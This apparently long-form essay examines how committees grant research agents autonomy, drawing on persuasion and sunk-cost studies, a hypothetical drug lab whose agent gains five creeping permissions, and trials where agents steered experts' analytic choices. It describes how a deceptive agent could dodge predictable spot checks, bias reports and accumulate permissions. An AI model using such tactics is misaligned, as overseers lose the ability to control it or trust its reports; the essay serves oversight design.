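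Many software developers seem to want more than a good record from a coding agent before they give it more autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about granting that autonomy. Reliability came up in 66 per cent of the answers, but 59 per cent included a request for agents whose actions are limited, observable or reversible. These features limit the harm if the record turns out to be misleading.

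Some agents now adjust their own autonomy based on trust built through past behaviour. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that does this using its interactions with the user over many sessions. This could spare users from constantly changing permissions, and a survey of 21 engineers found that setting the right level of autonomy frustrated them. But an agent can learn only from feedback, and users give none on the mistakes they miss. Shukla notes that subtle bugs made by coding agents do get past code review.

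A committee can also be too suspicious. Morris shows that a good adviser may lie to protect his reputation if the truth is what a bad adviser would say. An honest research agent might have found that sign-offs waste time. If the committee treats saying so as a sign of bad intentions, an agent that needs the committee's trust has a reason to keep quiet, and the committee loses useful information. The committee does better to examine the evidence for the request than to hold the request against the agent.

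An agent's record deserves the most weight when the agent could have gained by misbehaving, had the means to do it, and had little reason to expect to be caught. A weekend of harmless dye experiments meets none of these conditions. Several months of access to the chemical stores would come closer, if someone later checked the stock against the agent's reports and the agent had not known about the check in advance.

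An agent may sincerely claim too much, so the committee also needs a record of how it has done on tasks like the ones it would do with the new permission. Somebody other than the agent should choose the tasks, count every attempt and check the results. A thousand easy successes by 50 copies of an agent are weak evidence of how any of them would handle a dangerous experiment, and a new version of the model may not behave like the old one.

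The committee already has a useful record of the proposals that scientists rejected or changed. Without sign-offs, each of those experiments would have gone ahead as proposed. Suppose scientists stopped 12 of the last 600 proposals, and three of those 12 would have produced something toxic. At that rate, 2,000 experiments a year without sign-offs would include about ten toxic ones, plus any that the scientists failed to notice. This estimate covers only honest mistakes, because a deceptive agent would have known that a scientist would read every proposal.

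## How each concession makes the next one easier

Granting a permission also affects the committee, which has now said yes once and will have to explain that decision if things go badly. Psychologists have studied two ways one concession could lead to another. In "foot-in-the-door", someone who agrees to a small request becomes more willing to agree to a larger one, even though nothing has gone wrong. In escalation of commitment, which led Elf to sign its second contract, someone commits further after bad news. The two have different evidence and different remedies, though people often confuse them.

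### A small request, then a larger one

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). Posing as a consumers' group, they telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they made a much larger request, asking whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours to count and classify all the household products. About 53 per cent of the women who had received the small request agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who heard only the large one. Familiarity with the caller explained little of this, since only 28 per cent agreed when the callers had earlier described the group but asked for nothing.

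In a second experiment, the researchers asked residents to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front gardens. Only 17 per cent agreed when this was the first request, but 76 per cent agreed if someone had asked them two weeks earlier to display a three-inch safe-driving sign. Even an earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to 47 per cent, although a different person made the second request. Each group had only 19 to 25 people.

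Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that these percentages include people who refused the small request. About a third of the women in the telephone experiment refused it, and none of them agreed to the large one, so the rate among the rest must have been close to 80 per cent. The lower figure is still fairer, because leaving out the refusers would compare the more obliging members of one group with everyone in the other. Records of past permissions can mislead in the same way, because overseers who granted small requests and later granted large ones may simply be people who tend to say yes.

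Later research found a much smaller effect than the 1966 telephone experiment, whose result works out to a correlation of about 0.32. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled many experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that about 58 per cent of those who received a small request first agreed, compared with 42 per cent of the others.

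Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine (*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, 2020). In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Fewer people complied in 2013, and if hardly anyone will agree to let strangers go through their cupboards, even a real effect is hard to detect.

The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour for no obvious reason conclude that they are the kind of person who does such things. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, lists this as one of six possible processes, alongside others such as conformity and a wish to be consistent. If the usual explanation is right, payment should weaken the effect, because paid helpers can attribute their help to the money. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) tested this by asking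 people for a 25-minute interview. Of those who had already given a short interview without payment, 64 per cent agreed, compared with 33 per cent of those who had been offered $1.50 for the short interview and 45 per cent of those who had received no earlier request.

This is mildly reassuring for the drug company. A committee that grants a permission in return for faster research can explain its decision by the benefit, and need not conclude that it is the kind of committee that trusts agents. But Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only for requests that serve a good cause, and developing a drug for patients is a good cause. Waiting between requests may not help either, because the length of the delay made no difference in their analysis. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both the delay and the person asking, and the technique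 worked in three of the four combinations.

A small effect can also add up over a series of requests. Suppose an overseer would grant a single request 42 per cent of the time, but 58 per cent of the time after granting the previous one. The chance of granting five in a row would be 4.8 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent if earlier concessions had no effect. The experiments tested only two requests, so this calculation is only a guess about longer series.

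### Putting in more after bad news

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students play a senior manager. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others were told that somebody else had already chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from students who had not. Students whose own choice had done well also gave it about $9 million.

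Staw argued that people invest more to justify their earlier decision. They may also do so because of sunk costs, which are the money, time or effort they have already spent and cannot recover. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) studied people buying theatre season tickets, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive a discount. Over the next six months, those who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays, compared with 3.3 for those who paid less, although they all held the same ticket.

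Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane when a rival began selling a better one. If the company had already spent $9 million of the $10 million budget, 85 per cent said they would spend the last million. If it had spent nothing, only 17 per cent said they would spend a million on such a plane.

The researchers attribute this to a wish not to appear wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies of the same idea and got the same result in two. People who have already spent money also rate the project's chance of success more highly, but this does not fully explain their persistence. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told participants the exact chance of success, and sunk costs still made them more likely to continue.

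Research supports sunk costs as a cause of escalation. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and found strong evidence that people are more likely to escalate when they have already put in more money and time.

The evidence on personal responsibility, the cause Staw proposed, is mixed. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) repeated his experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. The study also found that people who were good with numbers were no less prone to escalate, but it could hardly have found a difference when nobody seemed to be escalating. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this failed replication alongside a 2022 study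 with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

Responsibility may matter more when people face a loss. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran an escalation experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. Participants' reactions to bad news depended on whether it came with a financial loss and whether they had made the first investment themselves. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, found that escalation was predicted better by prospect theory, in which people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, than by self-justification.

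More information may not solve the problem. In experiments by Schultze et al. (2012), people responsible for the first decision reinvested more but did not search for information in a biased way, which suggests that any bias lies in how they weigh what they find. A research director could therefore read every unfavourable report on the agent and still extend its permissions.

### When going on is the right decision

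Putting more into a project after bad news is not necessarily a mistake. Money already spent is gone whatever happens next, so a sensible decision depends only on future costs and benefits. If p is the chance of success, B the benefit of success and C the cost of finishing, it is worth continuing when

p × B > C.

Suppose it takes 40 weeks of staff time to refit the laboratory so that the agent can work unattended, and success would save 60 weeks. At the start, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The expected saving is 30 weeks, which is less than the refit would take, so the company should not begin.

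The company begins anyway and spends 30 weeks on the project. The first tests go badly, and the chance of success falls to 25 per cent. Finishing would take only 10 more weeks, and the expected saving is 15 weeks, so the company should continue, even though it should never have started. If the tests had cut the chance to 10 per cent, the expected saving would be only six weeks, and the company should stop. Neither calculation includes the 30 weeks already spent.

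An outsider who saw only bad news followed by more spending could not tell these two cases apart. The director could ask whether a newcomer who was given the unfinished project for free would pay to complete it. He could also imagine that the company had spent three weeks on it instead of 30, with the same 10 weeks still to go. If that would change his mind, the sunk cost is influencing him.

If the director puts p, the chance of success, at 25 per cent because he has already spent so much, and the true chance is 10 per cent, the formula will lead him to the wrong decision even though his arithmetic is correct. Somebody with no stake in the earlier spending should therefore estimate p.

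Estimates of the work remaining can also mislead, as when Elf's dry well supposedly needed only another 200 metres of drilling. If a project always seems to need 10 more weeks, each extension can look worthwhile, but five extensions add up to 50 weeks. When the remaining work never shrinks, the estimates were probably wrong, and the committee should also lower its estimate of p.

A concession can also make turning back more expensive. The money spent on refitting the laboratory is a sunk cost, but if the company has since dismissed its night-shift chemists, it would have to hire new ones before it could restore sign-offs at night. The committee should count that future cost when it decides. Even an unbiased committee could therefore find each permission harder to withdraw than the last.

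### What makes people stop

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to get people to respond to evidence that a project is failing. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

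The evidence that judging people on how they decide helps them stop in time is now doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication from 2021, in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used materials as close as possible to the original and then tried again with a stronger version. A company may still want to judge its director on how he decided, since a good decision can turn out badly, but it shouldn't count on this to make him stop.

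Research on product development supports setting targets in advance. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) studied managers deciding whether to continue with a failing new product. The managers were less likely to persist if they had committed to a stopping rule, a written condition, set in advance, for ending a project or permission. Choosing a target before the bad news also helps because nobody yet has a failure to justify.

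Planning in advance to reconsider at a particular moment may also help. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, Doerflinger et al. (2017, *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*) asked participants to plan to deliberate carefully at a critical point. This made them less likely to stick to a failing course.

Another common remedy is to bring in a new decision-maker. In Staw's experiment, people who had not made the first choice gave the failing division about $4 million less, a fifth of the available money. Given the later replications, the usual benefit is probably smaller, and it depends on who takes over. In three experiments, *Vicarious entrapment* found that new decision-makers also escalated if they felt connected to the person who made the first decision, for example after taking that person's perspective. The director's deputy might therefore be little better than the director,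 especially if the director has explained his reasons at length during the handover.

The committee may also find it easier to stop if it keeps in mind who could get hurt. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) found that past spending influenced people less when continuing would harm others. A report that describes a failing permission only in terms of weeks and money leaves out who could be harmed.

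### Five permissions

Suppose the committee refuses the agent's original request to end all sign-offs, and the agent then asks for something smaller. The refused request may help the agent, because people are somewhat more likely to accept a modest request just after refusing a large one. Dillard and colleagues put this effect at 0.15, about as small as the foot-in-the-door effect, and found it only when the second request followed quickly.

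The agent asks to repeat approved experiments overnight, and the committee agrees because a scientist has read each one. A month later, the agent points out that exact repeats teach it little, and asks to vary temperatures and quantities by up to a fifth. Then it asks to substitute other chemicals from the laboratory's store. The committee agrees again, on the condition that the agent sends a scientist a list of planned experiments each morning.

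By now the three permissions should have saved six weeks, but they have saved only one week. The agent says it keeps waiting for supplies and asks to order chemicals itself, within a monthly budget. The director has argued for every permission so far, and the company has paid to refit the laboratory. He treats the shortfall as a reason to grant the fourth request rather than to stop. This may be escalation, but the request makes sense if purchasing records show that supplies really did cause most of the delay.

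Two months later, the scientists have not changed anything on the morning list. The agent asks to replace the list with a weekly report and to run any experiment within its budget.

The table gives invented figures for how much each permission adds to the yearly chance of a serious accident, which starts at 0.3 per cent.

| Permission | Why it seemed safe | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
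| Repeat approved experiments | A scientist has read each one | 0.2 |
| Vary temperatures and quantities | The ingredients stay the same | 0.4 |
| Substitute chemicals from the store | Safety staff have cleared everything in the store | 0.6 |
| Order chemicals | A scientist sees the list each morning | 0.8 |
| Run any experiment and report weekly | The scientists have stopped making changes | 0.9 |

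Suppose the company requires a full safety review for any change that raises the risk by at least one percentage point, and will not accept a total above 2 per cent. None of the five permissions triggers a review, but together they raise the risk to 3.2 per cent. The fourth permission takes the total past the limit, but this goes unnoticed because nobody is adding up the figures.

Later permissions also removed the conditions that had justified earlier ones. The committee let the agent vary quantities because the ingredients would stay the same, then let it change the ingredients. It allowed substitutions because safety staff had cleared everything in the store, then let the agent decide what to stock. It allowed orders because a scientist would see the morning list, then abolished the list. The agent now designs its own experiments, buys the materials, runs the work and writes the only account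 of it. The request that the committee refused was for less than this and did not mention buying anything.

The committee went wrong by ignoring every risk below one percentage point and by treating its earlier permissions as settled, not by moving in small steps. If it had correctly compared the full added risk of each permission with its added benefit, and granted only those worth the risk, the total would have been worth accepting too.

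The committee also knows more now than it did at the start, so it may have good reason to allow things it once refused. It should therefore ask whether, given what it has learned, it would approve all five permissions together today if none were yet in force, not just whether it would have approved them on the first day. At 3.2 per cent, its own limit would require it to refuse.

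## Why expertise can fail to protect reviewers

After five small permissions added up to an unacceptable risk, the drug company might want better experts on its safety committee. They would help in some ways, since a toxicologist will stop a dangerous mixture that a lawyer would approve. But experts can easily mistake knowing their field for knowing how people get deceived in it.

### Knowledge and confidence among investors

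Investment fraud victims did better than non-victims on financial questions in the 2006 study, which raises the possibility that knowledge harms people by making them overconfident. Rand, McCrae and Martin (2025), in *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims*, tried to separate knowledge from overconfidence using a 2018 survey of 1,989 Americans who held investments outside their retirement accounts. The survey included a ten-question quiz and asked people to rate their own investing knowledge from 1 to 7.

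The researchers put the 1,093 people with high quiz scores in a "high-knowledge" group, however confident they were. They classed another 490 as overconfident because they had low scores but rated themselves above average. The remaining 406 had low scores and low confidence. They then compared the groups on attitudes and habits that earlier research had linked to fraud victims, after adjusting for income, education, race and the size of people's investments.

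The overconfident investors had the most faith in the regulation of American markets, felt the most comfortable making investment decisions, and were unusually willing to take high risks for high returns. The high-knowledge investors traded most often and kept the most in shares. Both groups therefore resembled fraud victims, though in different ways. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the overconfident investors also worried most about fraud and were the most likely to check a financial professional's background. However, the statistical model for background checks explained very little of the variation.

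The study did not record whether anyone had lost money to fraud, and trading shares can be sensible. Its definition of overconfidence also leaves out the kind most likely to affect a research director, because someone who knows a great deal, but less than he thinks, would count as high-knowledge.

Other research suggests that knowledge helps. Rand and colleagues cite a study of 5,500 Americans by Engels and colleagues (2021), in which people with more financial knowledge were better at detecting fraud, while good habits such as budgeting were not enough. But fraud in that study meant unauthorised access to someone's accounts. Financial knowledge can help a person spot a strange withdrawal on a bank statement, but a dishonest broker is harder to spot because he can offer an explanation for anything that looks strange.

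In an interview published by The American College of Financial Services (*Overconfident and Knowledgeable Investors May Be At a Higher Risk*, 2022), Rand argued that investors need to learn specific ways to recognise fraud as well as more about investing. He also suggested that knowledgeable people may ignore signals they would notice if they were less confident. His survey didn't test that idea, but it would help explain why the 2006 victims were worse at recognising con men's lines.

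The toxicologist on the safety committee has a similar gap. She knows which compounds are dangerous together, but she may never have studied how a report can mislead with only true statements, such as a comparison of the agent's best month with the scientists' worst.

### Two magicians in a psychic laboratory

In 1979, the aerospace executive James McDonnell gave Washington University in St Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers. The physicist Peter Phillips ran it. James Randi, a magician who also had a career exposing false psychics, sent Phillips a list of precautions against trickery and offered to help for free. He also arranged for two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer as psychics. Randi called this Project Alpha and told them to confess if anyone asked directly whether they were cheating.

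The tricks were simple, according to Randi. The researchers measured each spoon before and after a session and identified it by a tag on a loop of string. Shaw and Edwards swapped the tags, so a spoon seemed to have changed shape when it was measured again. When they had to name pictures in stapled envelopes, they pulled out the staples, looked inside and pushed the staples back through the same holes.

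The researchers measured the spoons' shapes accurately, which physicists know how to do, but took much less care to check that they were measuring the same spoon each time. A magician would have checked the identifying tags first.

Other parapsychologists criticised the laboratory's controls in 1981. Phillips then tightened them, and the young men's apparent powers faded. Randi revealed the hoax in 1983. The researchers had not claimed to have proved that the powers were real. One hoax, known mainly from the account of the man who planned it, can't show how often scientists are fooled, but it shows that able scientists can miss simple tricks for a long time, even after a specialist has sent them a list of what to look for.

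### Why an opponent defeats ordinary methods

Metal bends the same way whatever a physicist believes and wherever he looks. Scientists therefore have good methods for dealing with errors that occur regardless of how anyone checks for them. The most familiar is to repeat a measurement and take the average. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the standard deviation of the random error from s to s/√n, but it doesn't reduce a bias that someone has added to every measurement.

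Suppose each of the research agent's time trials has a random error of four weeks, and the agent always leaves out the time needed to set up the machines, which inflates every estimate by five weeks. Averaging 100 trials reduces the random error to 0.4 weeks, but the average is still five weeks too high. The extra trials make the committee more confident in a wrong figure because it looks more precise.

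Spot checks can also fail if a deceptive agent can predict them. Suppose five of the agent's 100 experiment reports are wrong and the toxicologist has time to check 20. If the errors are accidents, she has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the agent is deceptive and can predict that she will check the 20 most expensive experiments, it can put all five false reports among the other 80, and her chance is zero. She can restore the 68 per cent chance by choosing the 20 at random after the agent has filed its reports. This works even if she doesn't know how the agent might cheat.

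Some professionals, such as auditors, anti-doping officials and computer security specialists, assume that somebody may study their checks and work around them. A committee with four chemists might gain more from adding one of these people than from adding a fifth chemist.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Expert reviewers who use an AI agent may not be making the decisions that matter, even if the agent doesn't try to trick them. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make those decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (using data to work out what caused what) to analyse a farm advisory programme with Claude Code and recommend what to do with the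 programme.

The participants were reasonably well qualified. They had passed a test of causal inference, and 65 per cent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

A fictional farming co-operative wanted to know whether to offer the programme to all its farms or discontinue it. Its board would continue only if the programme raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four decisions on the way to a recommendation:

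- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences
- whether to estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether it meets the board's threshold.

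For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The participants didn't know about the coin flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The coin flips are the main control in the design. An analyst who agrees with an agent may already have held the same opinion, but prior opinions can't explain why analysts' choices match the options picked by the coin flips.

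If the agent had no influence, participants would have chosen its side about 50 per cent of the time. They did so 86 per cent of the time. The difference between 86 and the 14 per cent who chose the other side is 72 percentage points, which is also a rough estimate of how many decisions the coin settled. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever side the agent took, and would have matched the agent half the time by luck. (This assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it.)

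The researchers had registered four effects to measure, although they did so after the first 17 participants had started.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's lean (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Changing sides after taking a position | 53 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending against one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

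When participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time. The effects on the final recommendation could be due to chance. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because the four earlier choices determined the estimate on which the analyst based it. In an unplanned analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

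Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience, but it does not support the idea that senior people are immune.

### Following the agent was not an error

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who took the agent's advice had not made a mistake. An honest argument for one of two equally good methods is an adequate reason to choose it. The trial therefore measures influence, and does not show that the agent made anyone's analysis worse.

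The agent may have made the work better. Serious flaws appeared in 6 per cent of the analyses done with it and 55 per cent of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes with it and 90 without. But the 55 per cent is only six of 11 people. Those 11 chose to work without AI rather than being randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

The set-up also probably increased the agent's influence. The researchers had told the agent to take a side, there was only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion for it to overturn. A toxicologist reviewing a proposal in her own speciality might resist more. Yet agents can have strong preferences without being told to take a side. KIberblick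 reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

For the drug company, the danger is a series of defensible choices that all favour the same conclusion. Suppose the agent has completed a trial period and helps the committee estimate how much time full autonomy would save. The analysis involves four choices, each between defensible options. The estimate starts at 20 weeks, and each choice adds three weeks if it favours the agent or subtracts three if it doesn't, so the result can range from 8 to 32 weeks. The committee wants to see at least 25 weeks, which requires at least three of the four choices to favour the agent.

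If the reviewers made each choice by tossing a coin, the estimate would exceed 25 weeks about 31 per cent of the time. If they followed the agent on 86 per cent of the choices, with each choice independent of the others, it would exceed 25 weeks about 90 per cent of the time. A second expert who checked this analysis for mistakes would find none. She would have to rerun it with the other options to see how much the result depended on the reviewers' choices.

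The agent need not intend any of this. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs about questions in fields such as public health and biology, then had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, although nobody had told them to produce a particular result. They tried different kinds of analysis and tended to select final versions that matched their assigned beliefs. A research agent that sincerely expects to save a year might likewise favour analyses of its own record that support that expectation.

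Expertise seems more useful when there is a wrong answer to find. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. The study is small, but the result makes sense because experts can recognise an invalid method, and the coin-flip trial didn't contain one.

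When 50 professional mammogram readers used detection software, the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers, according to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. But six people is a very small group, and if the researchers ranked the readers by their scores without the software, the top six may have ranked highest partly by luck, which would explain some of the decline.

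### Why reviewers can't vouch for their own independence

After the trial, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer, and nobody suspected that its opinions had been assigned.

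These participants may have been honest, and even right, about their reasons. Someone who asks an analyst why she chose yield per hectare wants to know the case for that measure, which may be sound no matter who first made it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the participants or they just went along with it. The 15 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that written justifications don't reveal an agent's influence than that people are unaware of it.

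A reviewer who sincerely says she judged independently can't know that she did. She would have to know what she would have decided if the agent had argued for the other side, and she never experienced that. She can remember weighing the arguments and finding one convincing, but she would probably remember the same thing if the coin had landed the other way. Even the researchers can estimate the agent's influence only across a group, so they can't say which of the 50 analysts would have chosen differently.

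An invented example shows how little a reviewer's own account reveals. Suppose the agent's lean settles the judgement of 72 per cent of reviewers, and 85 per cent of those reviewers don't mention the agent when they explain their decision. Suppose also that reviewers who would have decided the same way regardless never mention it. Among all the reviewers who don't mention the agent, the share whose judgement it settled is

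(0.72 × 0.85) / (0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28) = 69 per cent.

Reading the explanations has moved the committee's estimate only from 72 to 69 per cent. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) similarly concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

Experience may make people's accounts of their own judgments less reliable. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with manipulated prices to undergraduates and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The false prices swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and the neighbourhood, because they knew enough to give a respectable reason for whatever figure they reached.

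Companies usually treat a signature as evidence of independent judgement. If five committee members all prepared with the same agent, their signatures may reflect one opinion. Asking them to confirm their independence on a form would not help, because all five would sincerely confirm it. The company could learn more by copying the trial, giving some reviewers an agent that argues for the permission and others an agent that argues against it, and measuring how far their decisions differ.

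### Experts who were not fooled

Expertise has also exposed false claims. Harry Markopolos, who wrote the complaint to the SEC about "the world's largest hedge fund", was an options specialist at a Boston firm that wanted a product to match Madoff's returns. He could do mathematical modelling that few other people could. He told Congress in 2009 that he suspected fraud within five minutes and needed about four hours of modelling to prove it.

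But he also had evidence outside Madoff's control, since anyone could look up how many options the exchanges traded. He had no money with Madoff and no deadline, and he kept working on the case for years. His firm competed with Madoff and he hoped for a reward, so he stood to gain if the claim was false, whereas Madoff's investors had every reason to hope it was true. Horowitz, who bent the ruler at Elf, likewise came from outside and had not recommended the invention to anyone.

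Some successful investigators were not experts in the field. In 1988, the journal *Nature* published a paper from Jacques Benveniste's laboratory near Paris, which reported that an antibody solution still affected blood cells after the researchers had diluted it until no antibody remained. The journal then sent three people who were not immunologists to watch the experiment: its editor, John Maddox; Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific misconduct; and Randi. They had the laboratory repeat the work with coded tubes, so that nobody counting cells knew which tubes held the antibody, and the effect disappeared. The visitors concluded that the laboratory had deluded itself. Benveniste rejected their verdict and called the visit a witch-hunt.

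These cases are successes that people remember, so they can't show how often outside experts miss a false claim. They do suggest that the drug company should give its toxicologist instrument logs directly from the machines, samples whose contents the agent doesn't know, and enough time to use them. She should also have no share in the credit for the promised year. If the agent's promise is true, a month of these checks would put off the benefit by a month, which is a modest delay when the permission covers the chemical stores.

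## How persuasive AI systems are today, and whether they use it

In the coin-flip trial, experts usually followed an agent instructed to argue honestly. An agent seeking more autonomy might try harder to persuade them. How much the drug company should worry depends on whether AI systems can persuade people, whether they try to without being told, and whether their attempts work outside experiments. Researchers know a good deal about the first question and much less about the other two.

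### Champion debaters against AI

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with an AI chat about a non-political topic.

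| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with an AI coach | 9.7 |
| AI systems | A prompt | About 13 |

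All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these, 43 returned for the second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI average.

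In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI system or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. But people may give away part of a £1 bonus more easily than their own savings, and the canvassers had to type their appeals.

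*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Granting an AI a permission is an action, so results on opinion change may be a poor guide to how a committee would vote.

### The advantage of saying more

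Over six messages, the AI systems wrote roughly 1,800 words to the people's 320. A human debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while an AI system produced 294 words in under a second.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

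This is good evidence that the lead depended on speed and length, but it doesn't show how. The restriction changed both at once, so either might matter more. Each extra claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular reader. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or have too little time to think of objections.

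Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05). *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested false persuasion directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. The AI systems could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative. But arguing against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

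Unlike these participants, the safety committee can read the agent's proposal over several days, which removes some of the advantage of speed, and can have claims checked. But an agent with no word limit could submit 400 claims instead of 37. If the toxicologist can check 40, the other 360 may still influence her colleagues.

People may also argue back less when they know they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI has a fixed position, so they see little point in trying to change it. A scientist who has seen the agent revise its plans after criticism might be more willing to argue.

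### Eight weeks of covert argument

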